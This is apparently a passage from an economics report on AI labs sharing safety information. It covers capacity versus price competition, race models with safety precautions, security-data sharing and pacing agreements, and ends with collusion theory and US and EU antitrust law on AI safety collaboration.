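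The Forum tries to separate these two effects by limiting how members use shared information. A member may use a shared jailbreak to strengthen its safeguards but not to improve its products in other ways. The separation cannot be complete, because if a lab is holding back a model whose safeguards are too weak, a rival's safeguard lets it release the model sooner.

### Do labs compete on capacity or on prices?

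Competition among AI labs resembles both quantity and price competition, so neither basic economic model describes it completely. Labs must arrange for data centres and chips well before they sell access to an AI model, as in quantity competition, but they can change the price of access overnight, as in price competition.

Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) studied this combination in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*. In their model, two firms that sell identical goods build capacity at the same time, see each other's capacity, and then set prices. Kreps and Scheinkman proved that each firm builds just enough capacity to produce the quantity it would have chosen in quantity competition, and that both charge the price at which buyers take all the firms can produce.

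Suppose the price that clears the market is 15 minus total output, a unit of capacity costs 3, and production within capacity is free. If two firms each build 4 units, the clearing price is 7 and each has revenue of 28. A firm that cuts its price gains nothing, because it already sells all it can make. A firm that raises its price to 8 sells only 3 units and takes in 24. So both charge 7. Knowing this, neither firm wants to build a fifth unit, which would lower the price to 6 and reduce that firm's profit from 16 to 15.

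If the firms choose capacity using private forecasts but learn the true demand before they set prices, the earlier results for quantity setters still apply as long as capacity is fully used. Kreps and Scheinkman's own model has no uncertainty, and their result depends on a suitably shaped demand curve, capacity costs that don't fall as a firm builds more, and several other conditions.

First, the buyers who value the product most must get the cheaper firm's units. If those units instead go to willing buyers at random, a firm that raises its price from 7 to 7.5 keeps some of the keenest buyers and takes in 28.1 instead of 28, so a price of 7 is no longer an equilibrium. *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model* (Davidson and Deneckere, 1986) found that firms then tend to build more capacity than in quantity competition. An AI lab that limits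 each user's requests, or serves whoever comes first, does not reserve its capacity for those who would pay most.

The capacity limit must also be firm. If a lab can rent an extra unit for 5, it gains almost 8 by charging slightly less than 7 and taking its rival's 4 units of sales. *Strategic Trade Policies with Endogenous Mode of Competition* (Maggi, 1996) shows that the outcome moves from price competition towards quantity competition as exceeding capacity becomes more expensive. Whether labs behave like quantity setters therefore depends partly on how easily they can rent more chips at short notice.

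Finally, demand must be strong enough to fill the capacity. In the example, if the demand level turned out to be below 12 instead of 15, each firm would want to charge more than the clearing price and leave some capacity idle.

A lab's computing capacity is a less exact measure of its output than a cement plant's capacity is. A lab divides its chips among serving customers, research and training the next model, and can move them between these uses. More efficient software also lets the same chips serve more people. Labs probably fit the quantity competition model best when chips are scarce and every lab has more customers than it can serve, and fit the price competition model better when chips are plentiful.

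### A race to release first

Labs may also compete to release a new capability first, which neither basic model covers. Suppose two labs race for a prize worth 16, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their total effort. A unit of effort costs a lab 1 if its approach is promising and 3 if it isn't. Both cases are equally likely, and each lab knows only its own cost.

| Unit costs of effort | Each lab's spending, no sharing | Each lab's spending, sharing |
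|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Both 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Each lab expects a profit of 4.5 whether or not they share. But sharing intensifies the race if it reveals that the labs are evenly matched, and relaxes it if it reveals that one has a clear advantage, so exchanging capability results could speed up or slow down releases.

Now suppose both labs have a unit cost of 1, and the prize is equally likely to be worth 24, if the new model can be sold safely, or 8, if a common hazard limits its use. Each lab runs a test that is right three times out of four. On average, each lab spends 3.90 and earns 4.10 without sharing, but spends 4 and earns 4 if they pool their results. When their tests disagree, the more optimistic lab is likely to win, so both have less reason to add effort. Pooling removes the disagreement, which makes the race closer and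 leads both to spend more.

Sharing know-how has a larger effect. If a lab with a cost of 1 gives a rival a method that lowers the rival's cost from 3 to 1, the lab's expected profit falls from 9 to 4, while the rival's rises from 1 to 4. Total effort doubles from 4 to 8. Their joint profit falls from 10 to 8, so the rival could not pay enough for the method to cover the lab's loss and still gain from the deal.

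### What the models predict

The next table combines these examples with the earlier results for two firms that sell substitutes. The results for know-how apply when the shared method lowers the recipient's costs and the giver receives no fee.

| What labs share | Capacity | Prices | Release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about a common hazard | Labs lose if their models are close substitutes, and otherwise can gain. Buyers gain. | Labs gain. Buyers lose if the hazard affects demand, and may gain or lose if it affects costs. | Labs lose slightly and race harder. |
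| Own capability results | Labs gain and buyers lose, if rivals learn little about their own prospects. | Labs gain and buyers lose if the results concern demand. Both usually lose if they concern costs. | No change on average. |
| A safety method | The giver loses. The recipient and buyers gain. | The giver loses. The recipient and buyers gain. | The giver loses, the recipient gains, and both race harder. |

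The first row matters most for the Forum, and its entry for capacity may be too pessimistic. That entry comes from models in which every firm has a noisy forecast, whereas a lab either finds a jailbreak or misses it. Çelik and colleagues' model fits better because its firms either detect a shock or miss it. In that model, firms that choose quantities and sell identical goods can gain from sharing. If this result also holds when the shocks are vulnerabilities in AI models rather than surges in demand, even labs with nearly identical products may want to share the vulnerabilities they find.

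Jailbreaks also avoid the problem of false reports, because the recipient can try the prompt on its own model. A claim about an unreleased model is much harder to check, so rivals have little reason to believe it unless someone with inside access confirms it, as the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could.

Hazard news can also have much larger effects than the linear models allow. In those models, firms adjust their output a little in either direction, and average output stays the same. But a lab that learns of a serious hazard may cancel a release, and one that learns a feared hazard is not real may release a model it would have held back. Sharing can therefore change how many models reach the market. Armantier and Richard found a similar effect from sharing cost information when airlines could choose which routes to enter.

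Some of the Forum's members also supply or partly own their rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing capacity to other AI developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. When a firm helps a rival that it supplies or partly owns, it recovers some of what it loses, so these firms have more reason to share than the table suggests. They may also have more reason to limit competition between the labs they have invested in.

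## Models of sharing when outsiders bear the harm

Total surplus leaves out external harm. If an AI model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, much of the damage falls on patients who never bought anything from the lab. Sharing safety data could therefore benefit society even if total surplus falls, or harm society even if total surplus rises.

### Pooling incident data

The following extension of the basic model does not come from the literature. Two developers sell products that cause the same harm t per unit to outsiders, where t has variance 1. Each developer has incident data that measure t with an independent error, also with variance 1. Developers compensate outsiders for a share s of the harm, perhaps because courts hold them liable, and outsiders bear the rest.

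For the developers, the harm is a common cost of s × t per unit. If they set quantities and sell identical products, the output rules for common demand apply with the signs reversed. Each developer makes 0.2s fewer units for every point by which its own signal exceeds the average harm or, with sharing, 0.222s fewer for every point by which the average of the two signals exceeds it. The variances of output are proportional to s², so sharing lowers joint profit by 0.012s² and raises consumer surplus by 0.028s².

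Expected total harm is average harm per unit times average output, plus the covariance between harm per unit and total output. Pooling doesn't change either average, but it lowers the covariance from −0.4s to −0.444s because developers cut output more reliably when the product is dangerous. Outsiders bear a share 1 − s of the harm, so their expected uncompensated harm falls by 0.044s(1 − s).

Suppose the developers set prices, with d = 0.5. Without sharing, each raises its price by 0.286s for every point in its own signal, and with sharing by 0.444s for every point in the average signal. Sharing raises joint profit by 0.107s² and consumer surplus by 0.026s², as in the earlier example with a common cost. A one-point increase in either price reduces total sales by half a unit, so the covariance between harm and sales changes from −0.286s to −0.444s, and uncompensated harm falls by 0.159s(1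 − s).

| Developers choose | Share of harm they pay | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Uncompensated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantities | 0.1 | −0.0001 | +0.0003 | −0.0040 |
| Quantities | 0.5 | −0.0030 | +0.0070 | −0.0111 |
| Quantities | 1 | −0.0119 | +0.0281 | 0 |
| Prices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prices | 0.1 | +0.0011 | +0.0003 | −0.0143 |
| Prices | 0.5 | +0.0268 | +0.0064 | −0.0397 |
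| Prices | 1 | +0.1073 | +0.0257 | 0 |

If developers pay for none of the harm, pooling data has no effect, because they have no reason to act on what they learn. But pooling helps outsiders if developers pay for even a small share. When developers compete by setting quantities and pay for a tenth of the harm, pooling saves outsiders about 34 times what it costs the developers.

Firms that sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to produce would still refuse to share information, so a government would have to require sharing or pay for it. A requirement might lead the firms to collect less data, as in Miwa's experiment. If their products differ enough, an enforceable agreement between the firms would be enough.

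Price setters gain from pooling their incident data, but neither would disclose unilaterally. The data add 0.020s² to each firm's profit if neither discloses and 0.074s² if both do. If only one discloses, it gains 0.014s² and the other gains 0.097s². Each firm therefore earns more by concealing, whatever the other does. Under reciprocal sharing, a firm that stops contributing also stops receiving, and its gain falls to 0.020s², so price setters would join willingly.

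Sharing demand forecasts can have the opposite effect on outsiders if the capabilities that buyers want most are also the most dangerous. Suppose each extra point of demand comes with h extra points of harm per unit, and developers pay for none of it. When firms that set quantities and sell identical products pool their demand forecasts, they sell more in strong seasons, and harm rises by 0.044h, which outweighs the 0.016 gain in total surplus if h exceeds 0.37. When firms that set prices pool their forecasts, they charge more in strong seasons. Total surplus falls by 0.026, but harm falls by 0.159h, so society gains if h exceeds 0.16.

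### Sharing security breaches

In the example, developers can reduce harm only by selling less, but real developers can also spend money on making each unit safer. Economists have studied how sharing information affects this kind of spending in computer security, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) observes that incentives in AI safety can resemble those in information security. Since 1998, the US government has encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), where companies exchange reports of attacks and ways to stop them, much as AI labs do through the Frontier Model Forum.

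In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) model two firms that each lose a fixed sum if attackers get in. Each chooses its security spending to minimise that spending plus its expected loss. When a firm shares, part of its spending also protects the other firm. The firms don't compete for customers in this model, so neither gains from a breach at the other.

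Suppose each firm would spend 10 on security without sharing, both must share half of their security work, and each unit of work a firm receives replaces one unit of its own. Each firm then spends 6.67 and receives work worth 3.33. Both are as secure as before, at two thirds of the cost.

If shared work is not a perfect replacement for a firm's own work, sharing can raise or lower security. In the next two examples, a breach causes a loss of 100, x is a firm's own spending, and y is the value of the work it receives.

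- If the probability of a breach is 1 / ((x + 1)(y + 1)), a firm on its own spends 9 and has a 10% chance of a breach. If it receives work worth 3, it spends 4 and its risk falls to 5%.
- If the probability is e^(−x² − 2x) / (y + 1), a firm on its own spends 1.70. If it receives work worth 1, it spends 1.56, and its risk rises from 0.185% to 0.195%.

If a firm that received help cut its spending until its risk was back where it started, another dollar would reduce that risk by more than it did before the help in the first example, and by less in the second. The firm therefore cuts less than this in the first example and more in the second. Gordon and colleagues prove that this comparison determines in general whether help lowers or raises the firm's risk.

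In their model, sharing always lowers the firms' own costs, and they conclude that it raises welfare. But their measure of welfare leaves out harm to outsiders. In the second example, the firm saves 0.13 while its chance of a breach rises by about 0.0001, so society loses if a breach costs outsiders more than about 13 times what it costs the firm. The theft of an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon would easily exceed that ratio, though a leak of customer records might not.

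Firms that can choose how much to share have a reason to withhold information. In the example where each firm spends 6.67, if A stops sharing while B continues, B goes back to spending 10. Half of that also protects A, so A needs to spend only 5. If B then stops too, both spend 10. Gordon and colleagues find that firms share nothing in equilibrium. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody about security incidents, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC.

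Their remedy charges each firm for the other's actual breach losses and pays it a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses would average if both firms behaved ideally. Each firm then acts as if it bore both firms' losses. The charge could also cover outsiders' losses, which would amount to setting s to 1 in the incident example, but someone would have to measure those losses first.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, add competition and find that firms may share voluntarily. In their model, two firms with different products decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices. Sharing can hurt a firm because news of its breaches may leak and drive customers away. But sharing also makes customers more confident in the rival's product, so the rival charges more, which lets the sharing firm raise its own price.

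Suppose that security investment in their model is fixed and a firm's sharing level runs from 0 to 1. Suppose also that full sharing would add one unit to the rival's sales at given prices, while leaks reduce the firm's own sales by the square of its sharing level. The firm then chooses a sharing level of d/4, where d again measures how closely the products compete. This level is 0.125 if d is 0.5 and 0.225 if d is 0.9. Firms with closer substitutes share more because they have more to gain from softer price competition. Both firms share too little, since a sharing level of 0.5 would add the most to their combined sales at given prices.

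The incentive disappears if sharing makes the rival's product less attractive overall. It also weakens if security costs depend on sales, for example when a firm pays for protection per customer. Sharing then lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer, and the rival cuts its price. AI labs face this kind of cost when a safeguard requires extra computing for every request, but not when they run a one-off test before release. Labs that set prices should therefore be more willing to share tests than ways to make safeguards cheaper to run.

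Gal-Or and Ghose also find that firms share more if one commits first, because the other responds by sharing more. Firms that choose their sharing and investment levels to maximise joint profit share more than firms that choose independently, but still less than the level that maximises total surplus. That surplus excludes outsiders' losses, and including them would raise the best level of sharing further wherever sharing prevents breaches that harm outsiders.

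### Research that helps rivals

Safety research costs money before anyone can share it, and a lab may do less of it if it expects rivals to use the results. The literature on this problem includes d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). A small model of this type shows when sharing discourages research.

Suppose two firms first choose how much research to do and then set quantities. The price is 15 minus total output. Research of x_A by firm A and x_B by firm B reduces A's unit cost from 3 to

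3 − x_A − βx_B,

where β (beta) is the share of a firm's results that reaches its rival. Research of x costs 3x². The firms either choose their research separately or choose it together to maximise joint profit, but they always compete on output.

| Share reaching the rival (β) | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen together | Fall in unit cost, separately | Fall in unit cost, together |
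|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 2.09 |

When firms share all their research but decide separately how much to do, each does half as much as it would if research were secret. Their costs fall by the same amount as with secret research, but they spend less on the research. If they also fund the research together, their costs fall by more than twice as much.

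Joint funding increases research only if β is above 1/2, because an extra unit of research by A changes B's output by (2β − 1)/3. If β is below 1/2, A's research mostly takes business from B, so firms that maximise joint profit do less of it. They do more if β is above 1/2, because the research then helps B more than it hurts.

The model also applies to research that makes a product less harmful, if the firms pay for the harm. If they pay for only half of it, share all their results and decide separately how much research to do, each does 0.23 units, compared with 0.48 if they paid for all of it. Deciding together raises the 0.23 to 0.46. Labs that share results but not research costs therefore do too little safety research, because each ignores the benefit to its rival and part of the benefit to outsiders.

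Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), as summarised by Gordon and colleagues, found that when firms set quantities, total surplus is highest if they coordinate their research and share the results. The same is true in most cases when firms set prices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that AI safety research is prone to underinvestment because its results are mostly ideas and algorithms, which spread easily, and its costs are upfront. The paper expects underinvestment to be worst for exploratory work.

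### Knowing how capable a rival is

The race in the last section had no safety precautions to skip. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, add them.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If μ is large, capability usually decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

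Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, which for two teams work as follows.

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, both choose a safety level of μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it divides this by 1 + e to get its safety level. Weak teams take the most risk.
- If everyone knows both capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. A leader with a rival close behind takes the most risk.

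The next table gives the resulting probability of disaster.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability, but labs can hardly avoid learning about their own models, so the last two columns matter more. At an enmity of 0.5, revealing capabilities makes the race safer if μ is below about 1.67 and more dangerous if it is above. A reckless winner requires two weak teams when each team knows only its own capability, but only two teams of similar strength when everyone knows both. As μ grows, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than pairs of similar strength.

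The stronger team always wins in this model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to it through a number m, called decisiveness. At m = 0, each team is equally likely to win, and the higher m is, the more a small advantage raises the chance of winning. The paper is about states racing for military technology, but its mathematics doesn't depend on the racers being states or the technology being military.

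With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, publishing capabilities reduces risk if m is below about 6 and increases it above that. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, and publishing also lets a team that is far behind see that it has little chance. When luck matters less, two teams that discover they are close both cut corners. The added risk from publishing is limited in this example, however, and under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the risk approaches about 49% with or without publishing as luck disappears entirely.

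Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work. If AI labs can now predict fairly well what more computing power will achieve, their race may be on the dangerous side of the threshold. But the result depends on both m and e, and nobody has measured either for AI labs.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of each danger. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Reliable information might have prevented this buildup. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved a small Soviet lead and made the United States speed up its satellite programme. These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, since the researchers chose cases that fit.

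They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, each team gets less of the benefit of its own caution and takes more risk. This version probably describes AI better, because a lab that comes second also runs dangerous experiments and releases models.

A recent experiment supports part of this account. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A lab that learns it is behind may therefore take more risks instead of giving up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a moderately hostile or less capable laggard deploys a risky technology only if it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version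 of that work found that a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

### Watching whether a rival slows down

In these models, teams choose their precautions once. If they can watch each other over time, information can also help them agree to slow down, because a lab may agree only if it can see that its rival has slowed down too.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

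In one version, a firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. Both firms go slowly as long as neither appears to have sped up, and race if one has. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even after the rival responds. A longer lag makes secretly speeding up more tempting.

A hypothetical example shows how much the lag matters. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a lab's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, that safety knowledge advances half as fast, and that labs discount future profits at 30% a year. Suppose also that there is a fixed yearly risk of disaster whenever development is ahead of safety knowledge.

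| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest lag at which labs can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, even if labs see everything at once |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9.5% | 8.7 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Showing rivals what is inside the lab therefore helps only at intermediate levels of risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators with inside access, such as METR, could shorten the lag. An evaluator would need to report how capable the lab's internal models are, soon enough for rivals to react, but not how the lab built them. Transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. With any lag, racing remains an equilibrium too, because a lab that expects its rival to race may do best by racing as well.

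The thresholds depend only on the firms' own losses from a disaster. At a yearly risk of 4%, the two labs in the example race even if they can see everything, although outsiders would hardly accept that risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account. The same problem arises in the incident example, where developers who bear none of the harm ignore the data.

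Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. When they can't observe each other perfectly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the other will stop first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a more extreme form of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead through research, and each takes into account all of the common hazard that its own research adds to. In the paper's calibration with three labs, 0.33% of input goes to research when only the contest between the labs is removed. Publishing everything reduces this to 0.06%, the share the labs would choose together.

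In the last section's race, giving a rival a better method instead doubled total effort, but there the labs still competed for a prize only one could win. Here they also share every later advance, so there is no lead to win. The result therefore fails if labs keep some research private, because they then have a reason to speed up again. If only domestic labs published, the result would also require a limit on foreign access. The paper distinguishes this policy from publishing safety findings, which has different effects. Labs are more likely to accept a partial exchange of capability findings, but that may bring none of the benefit.

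A leader can also share know-how in exchange for a competitor's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard in a technology race agrees not to pursue a risky technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side would lose by breaking it. When the rewards for leading are high, however, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. Such a deal protects outsiders by keeping a competitor out of part of the market, and anticompetitive agreements also keep competitors out.

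## Collusion, competition law and the dispute over AI labs

In the models so far, firms that share information still compete, except when they agree to slow a race. But data that help a firm plan its own output can also help it and its rivals restrict output together. Exchanges among competitors can therefore draw scrutiny under competition law, and some AI labs say that this discourages them from working together on safety.

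### How shared data help firms collude

In the first section's example, the price is 12 minus total output, and two competing firms each make 4 units and earn 16. If they agreed to make 3 each, the price would rise from 4 to 6 and each would earn 18. But A could then earn 20.25 by secretly making 4.5 units, even though the price would fall to 4.5.

Suppose that once a firm discovers its rival cheating, both go back to competing permanently. If discovery takes one season, the cheating firm gains 2.25 in that season and loses 2 in every later one. The agreement holds if each firm values next season's profit at least 53% as much as this season's. If discovery takes longer, the firms must value future profit more highly for the agreement to hold.

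Firms that want to collude must also agree on a target. Pooling forecasts removes the disagreement that comes from different estimates of demand. In the earlier season where A estimates demand at 13.5 and B at 12, A wants them to make 6.75 units in total and B wants 6. Clarke gives the example of a cartel in which some members think demand is shrinking by 5% and others think it is growing by 20%.

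Pooling information also makes cheating easier to detect. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler pointed out that a firm that loses customers can't be sure whether a rival secretly cut its price or the market was weak. Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled this problem with firms that see the market price but not each other's output. The firms start a price war whenever the price falls below a trigger level, and return to the agreement later. No firm in the model cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars, because firms would cheat if low prices didn't lead to one.

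To see how shared forecasts help, suppose that demand has a variance of 1, and that the two firms start a price war whenever the price is more than 1 below what they expected. If they don't share forecasts, the only expectation they have in common is the average price of 6. They start a needless war in 16% of honest seasons, and catch a firm that makes 4.5 units 69% of the time. Their pooled forecasts explain two thirds of the variation in demand, so if they share them, they start a needless war in only 4% of honest seasons and catch that firm 81% of the time.

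### Clarke's dilemma

In Clarke's model, society does best when firms share information but still compete, and worst when they share it and collude. The next table gives expected surpluses for the example, with m = R = 1 as before.

| | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete without sharing | 32.16 | 32.12 | 64.28 |
| Firms share and compete | 32.15 | 32.15 | 64.30 |
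| Firms share and collude | 36.17 | 18.08 | 54.25 |

Clarke suggests banning information exchanges as a second-best policy if the authorities can't prevent collusion once firms share information. Otherwise, the authorities could encourage exchanges and watch the firms more closely.

In this example, a very small risk of collusion is enough to justify a ban on sharing. Sharing adds 0.016 to total surplus, while collusion removes about 10. If the firms would never collude without sharing, a ban is better whenever sharing creates more than about a 0.16% chance of collusion. If the variances of demand and forecasting errors were both nine times as large, the threshold would still be only 1.4%.

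However, the threshold rises with the benefit of sharing, and Clarke's measure leaves out harm to outsiders. If shared warnings also spared outsiders an average loss of 2, a ban would be better only if the chance of collusion exceeded about 20%. The case for letting AI labs share hazard data despite some risk of collusion therefore depends mostly on how much harm to outsiders the sharing would prevent.

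### Unverified reports and secretive cartels

Firms may be able to police a cartel with reports that nobody can check. In *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna use Stigler's setting, in which each firm sees its own sales but not its rivals' prices or sales. They find conditions under which firms can collude almost perfectly if they report their sales to one another, but not if they stay silent.

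The scheme works because the firms' sales are closely correlated when they all charge the agreed price, and less so when one of them cheats. Suppose two firms each have high or low sales, and their sales match in 95% of seasons when both charge the agreed price. If one secretly cuts its price, its best guess about its rival's sales is right only 60% of the time. If the firms report their sales simultaneously and start a price war whenever the reports differ, cheating raises the chance of a war from 5% to at least 40%, even if the cheat lies about its sales to try to match its rival's report.

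In the one-season models described earlier, firms that can lie about their costs always do. But regular contact gives firms a reason to be truthful, so an exchange may be harmful even without an audit.

More information doesn't always help a cartel, though. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 10 or 14, and two firms see each other's output after each season. If they don't know demand when they choose output, cheating gains an expected 2.25 in any season, and the agreement to share the monopoly output holds if they value profit next season at least 53% as much as profit this season. If they learn demand first, cheating in a strong season gains 3.06, and the agreement holds only if that figure is at least 60%. The firms could still collude by restricting output less in strong seasons.

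In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky study firms that agree to stay out of each other's home markets. If a firm can see its rivals' prices and sales, it can invade a rival's market when doing so would be most profitable. Hiding the data makes cheating harder to detect but also harder to plan, and under some conditions the cartel earns more as a result. This may explain why several real cartels kept members' individual figures secret from one another.

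A competition authority therefore has to consider what kind of information firms exchange, not just how much. Data on rivals' past conduct mainly help colluding firms detect cheating. The Danish government published data of this kind on concrete prices, and prices then rose. Data on current opportunities, however, may tempt firms to cheat.

### Is sharing evidence of collusion?

Clarke argued that firms that pool their information without paying each other must be colluding. He would therefore treat trade associations that pool data as "prima facie evidence" of an illegal restriction of output.

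Kai-Uwe Kühn and Xavier Vives examined this inference in a 1995 report for the European Commission, *Information Exchanges Among Firms and Their Impact on Competition*. Its weakness is that the incentive to share depends on details that an authority may not know. In the earlier table of signs, only two of the six rows support it:

- firms that set quantities, sell close substitutes and share information about a common demand or cost,
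- firms that set prices and share information about their private costs, unless their products are very close substitutes and their costs are highly correlated.

In the other rows, competing firms would earn more by sharing information, so collusion isn't needed to explain an exchange. In some of these rows, the firms would need an enforceable agreement to share, but not an agreement on prices or output.

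Even these two rows have the exceptions described earlier, such as steeply rising production costs, reciprocal exchanges among several firms, and unravelling. An authority that relied on Clarke's inference alone would sometimes punish firms that were competing.

It would also let some cartels go unpunished, because firms that gain from sharing while competing may gain more by colluding. For the price setters with d = 0.5, pooling demand forecasts adds 0.27 to joint profit, while jointly raising the average price from 8 to 12 adds 16.

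A better test is whether the firms exchange more detail than they need for planning. Kühn and Vives are most suspicious of data on individual firms' prices and quantities, since aggregate figures can bring much of the benefit. In the basic model, a firm learns as much about demand from the average of equally accurate forecasts as from the full list. The average also hides each firm's forecast from the others if there are more than two firms. With only two, each can work out the other's forecast from the average and its own.

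### How the law judges an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide customers, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

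Two Supreme Court cases shaped how competition law applies to information sharing. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), firms that supplied about 90% of the cardboard boxes made in the south-eastern United States told each other, on request, what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer. They had not agreed on prices, and prices were falling. The Court still found the practice illegal, because it reduced price competition in a concentrated market where the products were alike.

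In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), makers of plasterboard had telephoned one another to check whether a rival had really offered a customer a lower price, which is the check that Stigler's cartel needs. But the Court held that exchanging price information is not illegal per se, since it can sometimes make markets more efficient and competitive. The Court said that judges should consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and that current prices are the most dangerous kind to exchange.

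EU law reaches similar results through Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its equivalent of per se illegality is a restriction "by object", which an authority can punish without proving any effect on the market. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors place exchanges of planned prices and output in this category. Disclosure by one firm can be enough if its rivals accept the information without objecting. In July 2024, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that an exchange can restrict competition by object even without a wider cartel. The case concerned Portuguese banks that had exchanged planned loan margins and lending volumes.

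In both places, much depends on the content of the data, their age, how far they are aggregated and who has access.

| Feature | More suspicious | Less suspicious | Economic reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Prices, costs, planned output | Hazards, total market demand | Firms can agree on prices and output |
| Age | Current or future | Old | Fast detection deters cheating |
| Aggregation | Each firm's figures | Averages over many firms | Averages hide who cheated |
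| Access | Competitors only | Buyers too | Buyers can look for a better offer |

The last row is the least reliable, because the prices of Danish concrete and Chilean petrol rose even though buyers could see the published prices.

### Guidance that US agencies withdrew

US firms used to have a numerical rule for surveys of prices and wages. In statements on health care, which other industries also relied on, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would normally not challenge such a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five firms contributed to each figure, none with a weight above 25%. The Danish figures were about three months old, but they would have failed this test because they named individual plants.

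The Department of Justice withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. A Justice Department official argued that software can now extract a rival's strategy even from old and aggregated data. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would set a stricter age requirement, allowing RealPage to train its models on landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old.

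In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They left in place a 2014 statement that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. In February 2026, they asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, replied that the guidelines should include a safe harbour for AI safety and security. It argued that the 2014 statement covers technical data, such as the signatures of known attacks, but does not adequately cover weaknesses of AI models, such as jailbreaks.

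The agencies were still revising the guidelines when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts about them in July. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that by August the agencies had issued no guidance on collaborating on AI security.

### Does antitrust law deter safety work?

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that competition law deters AI labs from working together on safety, even where the work is probably legal. A lab's lawyers may advise against a project because an investigation would be expensive whatever its outcome. Felstead suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. Closer collaboration, such as testing unreleased models or exchanging details of near misses, involves more sensitive information.

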